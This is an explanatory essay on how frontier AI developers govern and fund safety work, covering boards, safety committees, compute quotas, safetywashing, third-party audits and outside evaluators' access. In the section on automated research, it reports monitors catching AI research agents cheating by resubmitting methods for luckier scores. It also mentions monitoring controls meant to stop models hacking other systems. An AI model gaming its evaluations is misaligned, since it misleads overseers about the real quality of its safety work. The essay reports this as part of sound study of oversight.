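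On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" and would take as long as necessary to make sure its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that even more of the company's talent would have to go into checking them. He may be sincere, and Anthropic had already moved many staff to safety work by then. But the safety team's budget depends mostly on him, so his promise can protect the team only from other people.

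### How OpenAI's board lost to its staff

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit had about as much formal power as a board can have. It controlled the company that built ChatGPT, and its duty was to the charity's mission, which put humanity ahead of investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. Three days later Microsoft offered both men jobs running a new AI laboratory, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

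Neither the employees nor Microsoft had a vote, but they won because OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff, and Microsoft could employ those staff and already owned the computers they worked on. Besides their loyalty to Altman, the employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt.

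In the 2024 interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, an expert on non-profit law, argues that the employees wanted Altman back because they all had an interest in the for-profit company. OpenAI had moved the non-profit's own staff into that company, so few people remained to defend the non-profit. Its 2022 accounts showed only about $19 million in assets, while investors valued the company it controlled at $157 billion by the time of the interview. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, described the non-profit's directors as part-time volunteers.

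The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They gave the staff almost no explanation, so 700 people had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation they couldn't check. A board might have kept much more support if it had dismissed someone for releasing a model that failed its safety tests, and had published the results. The case therefore doesn't prove that staff will always side with management against safety.

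The episode does show how easily a board can lose its power when that power is only to dismiss people. The board had no budget to keep researchers working if the company collapsed, and no way to stop Microsoft from hiring them. A smaller power, such as a right to refuse a cut to one team's budget, would have been much safer to use, because employees don't usually threaten to resign over another department's computing resources.

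Anthropic's employees have their own vote through the Class E shares. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, they and the founders could achieve by voting what OpenAI's staff achieved with a letter.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, eleven days after the news that the company had dissolved the Superalignment team. Altman was one of its first members, so he helped supervise his own work. He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

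OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, along with the right to appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors. Because the non-profit was a charity, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, not to oppose the plan. They agreed in return for a set of commitments.

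Several of them concern safety. The committee stays with the Foundation, so the company can't abolish it. It can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and can attend all of the company board's meetings and receives the same safety information as the company's directors. Within a year of the reorganisation, the Foundation also had to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who didn't sit on the company's board.

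This is the strongest power over releases that any of the developers has publicly given to a body outside its management. Outsiders can also enforce it, because an attorney general can take a charity to court. According to CNA, OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when deciding on safety and security. A director could argue that the size of the safety budget is itself a safety issue, so the board couldn't lawfully cut it just to raise profits. That argument might work, but judges have decided very few cases on public benefit corporations.

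The undertakings have weaknesses too. The same people held most of the seats on both boards when the new structure began, so a Foundation director who overruled the company would often have been overruling their own decision. Kolter's committee is small and its members have other jobs, so they rely on OpenAI's staff to tell them what is wrong. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, he declined to answer, citing confidentiality. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped a planned release over security concerns, and CNA attributes that decision to the company without mentioning the committee.

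OpenAI could also try to renegotiate. An observer quoted by Fortune (2026) said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure was making a share sale difficult. That was speculation, but it is plausible, because Altman's return in 2023 and the reorganisation in 2025 both weakened the non-profit's control over the company.

The committee can stop the release of a model that hasn't had enough testing, and the threat of a delay gives managers a reason to pay for the tests. But the attorneys general didn't require OpenAI to give the committee any authority over the safety teams' budgets, jobs or chips. The threat of a delay also does much less to protect research that no release depends on. If OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team under the 2025 rules, the committee would have had no launch to halt, because none would have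 been waiting for the team's results.

The Foundation has its own money, unlike Anthropic's trust. In October 2025 it announced plans to spend $25 billion on health research and making society more resilient to AI. It could pay for safety research at universities and charities, but researchers inside OpenAI would still have to ask the company for compute and access to unreleased models.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

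Google bought DeepMind, a small British laboratory, in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. DeepMind's founders later spent years seeking more legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure used by non-profit groups, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google refused, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff that the talks had ended.

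DeepMind had little to bargain with. Its accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million, and all of its £266 million in revenue came from other companies in Alphabet, Google's parent group. That year Alphabet also wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. A laboratory in that position can't leave the parent company that pays for its computers, even though its employees can resign. Google could also fairly object to spending billions of pounds on an organisation it would no longer control.

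DeepMind's founders might have got better terms if they had insisted on them before the 2014 sale, when other companies also wanted to buy the lab. After the sale, they were asking Google to give up something it already owned. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, which made a separation even less likely.

Google DeepMind now relies on internal councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's AI principles, and its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with the risks of more powerful future systems. Under the 2025 versions of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that comes close to a dangerous level of capability needs a response plan, which bodies such as these councils review and approve. They could presumably delay a release by withholding approval.

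The councils' members are Google employees, so their independence depends on the people who decide their pay and promotions. In its public descriptions, Google doesn't explain what happens if the councils refuse to approve a plan and the chief executive wants to go ahead, or whether the councils have any say over the safety teams' staff and chips. Other shareholders can't do much about this, because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet.

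### Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta, so he can choose its whole board. Under Meta's February 2025 framework for dangerous models, a leadership team inside the company decides whether to approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta hasn't disclosed who approves its safety teams' budgets, or whether anyone outside management can object to a cut.

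xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status by May 2024, according to CNBC. It now belongs to SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. It too hasn't disclosed who sets its safety budget, or whether any director has a specific duty to protect it.

Meta has already accepted a stronger board committee for privacy. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection regulator, fined the company $5 billion for misleading users about their data and ordered it to create an independent privacy committee. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and only a supermajority of the board can dismiss them. The FTC wanted to end Zuckerberg's sole control over privacy decisions. The order shows that a regulator can restrict even a founder with most of the votes, but the FTC first had to catch the company breaking an earlier order.

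### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed a one-page agreement with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to add:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, for example to stop them from hacking into other systems.
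2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor that checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that reviews the audit reports and makes the company fix what they find.

The board committee is the most useful of these for a safety team. It would receive reports directly from auditors inside and outside the company, so a head of research couldn't keep bad news from the directors. It might also help indirectly with resources, because if an auditor found that the monitoring team had too few people to read its alerts, the committee could tell the chief executive to hire more.

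But the accord covers controls on models, and neither law firm's account of it mentions budgets. An auditor can check whether monitoring works, but has no reason under the accord to ask whether the company has stopped paying for long-term alignment research. The accord could even draw money away from that research, because a manager who has to pass an audit in January will want more people on monitoring.

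The companies can also ignore the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement and that some commentators doubt whether the controls are strict or clear enough. The word "independent" could also mean little at a company such as Meta, where one shareholder elects every director, unless the companies adopt something like the protections in the FTC's privacy order.

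Government officials met the companies on 3 December 2026 to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which lists SpaceX in place of xAI, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same day. More than two months after the signing, the companies had still only promised the main parts of the accord, and the promise about the board committee had the weakest wording.

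### Who approves the safety budget?

| Question | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's safety committee | Google DeepMind's councils | Board committees under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the safety budget? | No | Not among its published powers | Not disclosed | Not among their listed tasks |
| Appoint or remove the head of safety? | No, only directors | Not among its published powers | Not disclosed | Not among their listed tasks |
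| See findings directly? | Received release reports under the 2025 policy | Reviews safety practices, and its chair gets directors' safety information | Yes, for plans they review | Yes, through audit reports |
| Spend its own money? | Its share brings in none | Not disclosed, though the Foundation has money | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Stop a release? | Only through the directors it elects | Yes | Can withhold approval, but the final say is undisclosed | Can enforce fixes; no stated power to stop a release |
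| Who can overrule it? | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | The Foundation's board could replace its members | Probably Google's executives | Not specified |

No board body has a right to approve or veto a safety team's budget under the trust powers outlined in Anthropic's October prospectus, the published terms of OpenAI's undertakings, Google's framework or the accord. The European Union's code of practice comes closest, but it requires a board only to oversee safety resources, not approve them. A committee's charter or an internal board rule could go further, and companies don't always publish those.

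Each company's board could easily create the missing right by passing a resolution, without new classes of shares or an agreement with an attorney general. Anthropic's directors could require the safety and risk committee to approve the safety team's yearly budget and any large cut to its chips during the year, and OpenAI's could give Kolter's committee the same role. Management would lose some flexibility, and directors with other jobs might approve whatever the chief executive proposed. The directors could also repeal the resolution at their next meeting, but only by a recorded vote, whereas a head of research can now take the chips back without asking any of them.

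## Would a fixed share of spending or compute protect a safety team?

A board with the power to approve a safety team's budget would still have to decide its size, and could reduce it every year. A fixed share would set the amount in advance. Researchers have proposed several percentages, but they disagree on what the percentage should be based on.

### The one-third proposal

The best-known figure comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 25 researchers that *Science* published in May 2024. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper describes a third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, although that share would leave twice as much for everything else.

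Bengio and colleagues' main reason is that bigger models won't solve the safety problems by themselves. AI systems become more capable when developers add computing power, but some kinds of unreliable behaviour stay the same or get worse. Few people had worked on these problems (an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety), so more research might make progress. They concede that they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time, but argue that preparing too early would do far less harm than preparing too late.

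The paper gives no calculation to show why the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. It also counts a broad range of work toward that share. The list includes overseeing models that can mislead their testers and understanding how models work inside, but also reducing bias and defending society against cyberattacks. A developer could therefore reach a third without spending much on controlling future models.

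Later proposals have mostly been about compute. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*. It suggests that the US government require developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise if it worked. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety non-profits.

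The AI Futures Project's 25% is a share of all compute, while Bengio and colleagues' third is a share of research budgets. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. A third of that would be about 22% of all its compute, so the two proposals would give safety similar amounts. But the AI Futures Project's plan would leave only 5% of compute for capability research, far less than the other proposal would.

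Anthropic's own figure of 6% of research compute in a sample week is roughly 4% of all compute on the same estimate, far below either target, though Anthropic counted conservatively. There is no matching figure for money. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic didn't disclose its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus, where it acknowledged that this research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled staff.

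### Four rules in a good year and a bad one

Suppose a developer has an annual research budget of $6 billion, which pays for 100,000 chips at $50,000 each and 1,000 staff at $1 million each. The safety team has a tenth of both, or 100 people and 10,000 chips, which cost $600 million in total.

The next year the company grows fast and doubles its research chips and staff, so the research budget reaches $12 billion. The year after that, revenue falls by 20%. Because the company can't get out of many of its other contracts, it cuts research by a third, to $8 billion, which pays for 140,000 chips and 1,000 staff. The table shows the minimum each of four rules would guarantee the safety team.

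| Rule | Starting year | Fast growth | Falling revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of research spending | $600 million | $1.2 billion | $800 million |
| 10% of research compute | 10,000 chips | 20,000 chips | 14,000 chips |
| At least 100 staff | 100 people | 100 people | 100 people |
| Reserve of $1.8 billion, paid out over three years | $600 million | $600 million | $600 million |

Both percentage rules let the team grow with the company, but they also shrink it when the company cuts back. A team that doubled in the good year would lose a third of its money in the bad one. That is still much better than no rule, which would let managers cut the team's budget to almost nothing to protect the next launch.

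A share of spending doesn't determine what the money buys, so in the bad year managers could comply by giving the team 10 people and 15,800 chips. A share of compute guarantees chips but not the staff to use them. If the company only has to meet the share over a whole year, managers can borrow the team's chips for a spring launch and return them in the autumn, too late to test the model before release.

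A minimum headcount is the easiest rule to understand, and staff numbers attract press coverage. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. But under this rule, the team in the example would still shrink from 10% of research staff to 5% during the good year, and its 100 people could end up with no chips.

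The reserve gives the team the most stable income. In the good year, however, $600 million falls to 5% of the research budget, and it buys fewer chips if strong demand raises their price. The money also runs out at the end of the bad year, so the team would have to negotiate a new reserve when the company could least afford one.

Combining a share with a reserve would avoid most of this. Suppose the company pays 10% of its research budget into a reserve every year, and the team receives the average of the last three payments. If the payments in the two years before the example were the same as in the starting year, the team would get $600 million, then $800 million, then about $867 million. Its budget would grow more slowly in the good year but wouldn't fall in the bad one. The company would need to hold some of the reserve as prepaid computing time, since chips may not be available at short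 notice.

It would also matter where the company kept the reserve. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a fund for causes such as charities and workers who lose jobs to AI, which would receive 5% of its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund doesn't protect the safety team, but it shows the problem with holding a reserve in a company's own stock. If Anthropic is worth $2 trillion, the stake is worth $100 billion, and it would lose half its value if the share price halved, which is most likely when revenue disappoints. Anthropic would also wholly own the fund, so a safety reserve set up that way would need separate rules to stop the board from spending it on something else.

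### What counts as safety work?

Percentage rules only work if an outsider can tell safety research from capability research, and much research is both. For example, training a model to follow instructions more closely makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want. It also makes the model more useful, so a company would pay for that work even if it didn't care about safety.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks measured anything different from general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it to give each model a capabilities score. They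 ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and 0% means the rankings are unrelated.

Two benchmarks that researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with general capabilities. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public choose between two anonymous answers. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low, and the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A company could therefore train a larger model, get higher alignment scores, and describe the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

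Their method is a limited way to check a budget because it compares finished models, so it can't show whether a particular project was safety work. Many projects, such as studies of a model's inner workings, also don't produce a benchmark score. Some of the correlation might come from rich companies spending more on both capability and alignment. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. The models they tested are now old, so the exact percentages may no longer apply.

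More recent work at Anthropic suggests a better test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) looked for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. They compared each trained model with the same model before training, so a higher safety score couldn't come from using a larger model. They also tested each trained model's general knowledge, mathematics and ability to follow instructions, but only to reject methods that made the model less capable. Someone auditing a quota would also have to measure any gain in capability.

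Counting publications is simpler but less reliable. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a clear fall in the safety share of Anthropic's published research, but suggests this may be only because people working on products started publishing more. A share can fall because the rest of the company grew, even if the amount of safety work stayed the same.

### How relabelling defeats a quota

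Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute. It uses 6 for work that only improves safety, 20 for work that improves both safety and the product, and 74 for work that only improves capabilities. It can truthfully say that safety gets 6%, 16% or 26% of it, depending on whether it counts none, half or all of the mixed work.

If a law then requires 33%, the company can move 27 units to pure safety work, or count all its mixed work as safety work and move only 7. Managers will usually try counting the mixed work first, because moving chips delays a launch. They can do this without lying. Sam Altman's restatement of OpenAI's 20% pledge, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024), widened the range of work that counted towards it.

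A strict definition, such as Dean and Larsen's, would close the gap, but the company in the example would get no credit for its 20 mixed units, some of which may be its most valuable safety research. Managers trying to meet a quota would then have a reason to move chips from useful mixed projects to less useful pure safety projects.

The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results of everything they run on their safety compute, along with nearly all the code. If a company used that compute to improve its products, it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the benefit. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging the purpose of each project.

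The plan would also make it harder for managers to hold back embarrassing results. But a company that has to publish its code may protect its secrets by running safety experiments on an old model, and would then learn less about the new one. The AI Futures Project would let companies keep some code private, such as code that reveals a model's design, and auditors would have to approve any further exceptions. Some safety results also shouldn't be public, such as a reliable way to make a model help with a biological weapon. Deciding on each exception would require some of the judgement that the plan was meant to avoid.

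Published accounts would help even without a perfect definition. A company could report the pure and mixed totals separately and recalculate earlier years whenever it changed a category, so readers could see whether a rise came from new chips or from reclassified work. The auditors that Dean and Larsen propose could check a sample of projects against the company's internal records, including what managers expected from each project when they approved it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers have no standard method for such measurements, according to Business Today, so two companies' percentages can't currently be compared.

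### When agents do the research

A minimum headcount protects research less if AI agents can do the same work. In Chen and colleagues' study, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten alignment failures. They proposed methods, used each one to train a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared the results. Twenty-eight people with experience in safety research also had up to eight hours each to develop a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

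An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for its experiments, while the researchers received $150 an hour. At $4 an hour, the $1 million that pays for one staff member in the example would run 28 agents day and night for a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an earlier demonstration in which nine agents closed 97% of a performance gap on a safety problem with about $18,000 of compute, while two researchers closed 23% in a week.

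The contest favored the agents. The human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They also chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure, and many of the hardest safety problems have no benchmark.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents are least trustworthy on those problems. When answers are hard to check, agents' research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and the company may become confident in an unsafe model. This could happen even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues' monitors did, however, catch agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score.

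A safety team still needs people to choose the questions and judge the answers, though checking is already heavily automated. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, and that people see about 50 of them. Human researchers also give a team some independence that agents can't. The public learned about the Superalignment team's shortage of chips because people resigned and talked to reporters.

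Automation also makes a team easier to cut. By Greenblatt's rough formula for labour and compute, the hypothetical team that received a fifth of its planned chips would still produce about 48% of its planned output, because it kept all its staff. If agents running on those chips did all the labour, both labour and output would fall to a fifth. A manager who reassigned the chips would in effect be dismissing most of the researchers, without any layoffs for outsiders to notice. A fixed share of compute therefore becomes more important as agents do more of the work, while a minimum headcount becomes mainly a way to protect human judgement.

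### The case against quotas

A quota alone isn't enough, because a developer could meet it with research whose findings can't hurt the company, much as the tobacco industry's research council did with its grants. The quota would count what the company spent on safety, even if the company learned little. A quota is still useful because outsiders can audit chips, whereas they can't yet measure how much danger a study removed, and because a team with no chips won't discover much, whatever its managers intend.

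In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, Gan estimates that moving compute from customers to safety early on would reduce the chance to 51%. The 75% is an assumption taken from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan's model also assumes that safety compute produces knowledge that reduces danger, which critics of quotas dispute.

The need for safety work also changes over time. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to shift resources to spreading the use of AI or making the research safer. The AI Futures Project considers a constant share a poor substitute for a limit on risk, because a constant share slows development mostly at the start, when models are less dangerous.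 It would eventually prefer a maximum level of risk, judged by several outside assessors.

But somebody has to notice when a company crosses a threshold, and a safety team that lost its budget the year before may not be able to. The AI Futures Project also admits that companies would put pressure on the assessors, and that a limit on near-term risk might not encourage long-term research. A compute rule has a practical advantage after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because it would apply to every developer equally, whereas a government could use subjective risk judgements to punish a company it disliked.

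Gan's results give some support to a constant share. If total compute doubles every six months, the compute in a 5% share doubles too. A regulator who has to choose the share before knowing how well safety research works loses little compute compared with one who already knows. This doesn't hold when safety work also speeds up capabilities, so the problem of mixed research weakens this argument too.

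Finally, a legal minimum may become a maximum in practice if managers provide only what the law requires and tell the safety team that it has had its share. This is more likely when the minimum is low. A minimum of 25% of all compute could hardly hold back a company that now uses about 4% for safety, but the AI Futures Project's starting level of 5% might, if Congress never raised it.

A tax incentive could avoid this by rewarding companies for increasing their own spending. In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). A company would qualify only if it spent more than the year before and published its findings. The developer in the worked example could get the credit in its good year but not in its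 bad one, when the safety team would need it most. If it then raised safety spending from $800 million to $900 million, it would qualify again, though the team would still have a quarter less than at its peak.

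## How can findings be kept independent of the company that pays for them?

A safety team with a guaranteed share of compute still works for managers who may not want its findings published. Developers now invite outsiders to check their models, but outsiders whom the company chooses and pays have much the same problem. The best evidence on how to solve this problem comes from factories in India.

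### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so many auditors probably never took them.

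Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept.
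2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did, according to a summary of the research by Duflo and colleagues. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

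| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | About 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

The new rules therefore removed most, but not all, of the false reporting. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules. That makes it unlikely that the improvement came simply from the new system attracting better auditors.

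The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary), mostly because of cuts at the dirtiest plants. An honest report could seriously hurt a factory, because Gujarat's regulator had the power to punish it. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes together. The pool that paid auditors in place of the factory also paid nearly double the usual price. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A well-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat checks would do little to discourage an auditor who needed the factory to rehire them. To isolate the effect of who pays,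 researchers would need a group of plants that still chose their auditors while a pool paid the ordinary fee.

### Assignment, payment, checks and publication

A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator is in the same position as a factory under Gujarat's old rules. Assignment by a third party would be the hardest part of Gujarat's reform to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of groups can examine a frontier model, and they have different specialities. Random assignment would therefore make little sense, but a regulator or an independent fund could choose among them. The developer could object to an evaluator's conflicts of interest but not pick the replacement.

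A common pool is easier to arrange. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its pace from the third quarter of 2026, a 0.1% levy on it would raise about $68 million a year. Banks already pay for their supervision in roughly this way. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets most of its money from mandatory fees on those banks.

But a pool protects examiners less if companies can take their fees elsewhere. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which also depended on fees and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. An AI levy would need to charge a company the same fee whichever evaluator examined it.

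The money also has to cover the real cost of the work, which it didn't under Gujarat's old rules. Elizabeth Barnes, the founder of METR, writes that her organisation has to compete with developers for staff because the developers' safety arguments are becoming more complex.

Repeat checks could work well for AI because a second team can run the same test on an identical copy of a model. Suppose an evaluator misreports five results and a second team repeats each test with an independent probability of 20%. The chance that it repeats at least one of the five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But a model may answer differently each time, so the second team would need to run a test many times before it could call a result false. There is also no legal limit on how deceptive a model may be, and two honest teams could interpret the same transcripts differently.

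A right to publish matters more for AI evaluators than it did for the auditors in Gujarat, who reported to a regulator that could close a factory. Most AI evaluators have no such regulator to report to, so they rely on customers, journalists and legislators to react. An evaluator that can send its findings only to the developer depends on the developer to act on them.

### Who pays outside researchers?

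METR refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers, and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It depends on foundations, individual donors, the British government's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. But it uses large quantities of free tokens from developers for evaluations, research and engineering. METR would struggle to do much of its work without them, so a developer still has some influence over it.

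Other groups accept payment and disclose it. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Disclosure lets readers take the payment into account, but it hasn't removed the funding effect in medicine.

The AI Safety Fund is closer to a common pool. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with several philanthropists in October 2023, with more than $10 million for outside research. The independent Meridian Institute ran the fund until it closed in 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, took over. No single company controls the fund, but the companies can collectively let it run out of money.

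A developer has more control over grants it makes itself. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside work on superalignment, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It closed its own Superalignment team five months later. The Alignment Project, launched by the AI Security Institute in 2025, has a better design because the institute runs it. Anthropic and later OpenAI contributed money, but neither chooses which researchers to support.

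Taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither needs developers' money, but both test unreleased models mainly by agreement with the developers. The European Union has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a developer that refuses.

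### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI. That would be a large change. When two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, they initially had two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The team had so much material that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

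The companies and evaluators then argued over publication. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." Unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publications as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. Both companies had some reason to worry, because an evaluator who learns one developer's secrets may go on to work at a competitor.

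OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. As with a developer's own papers, such a delay can protect users or just keep the findings from coming out until after a launch.

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds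 that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague.

These are good terms, but only METR has them. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited access and publication rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, is in a lower tier whose members need Anthropic's approval to publish.

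Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic itself says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but its managers would still have a profitable relationship to protect.

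A METR report published on 5 November is an early example of redaction in practice. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind the estimate, but they know that evidence is missing, which they might not have known under an ordinary confidentiality agreement.

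### OpenAI's narrower version

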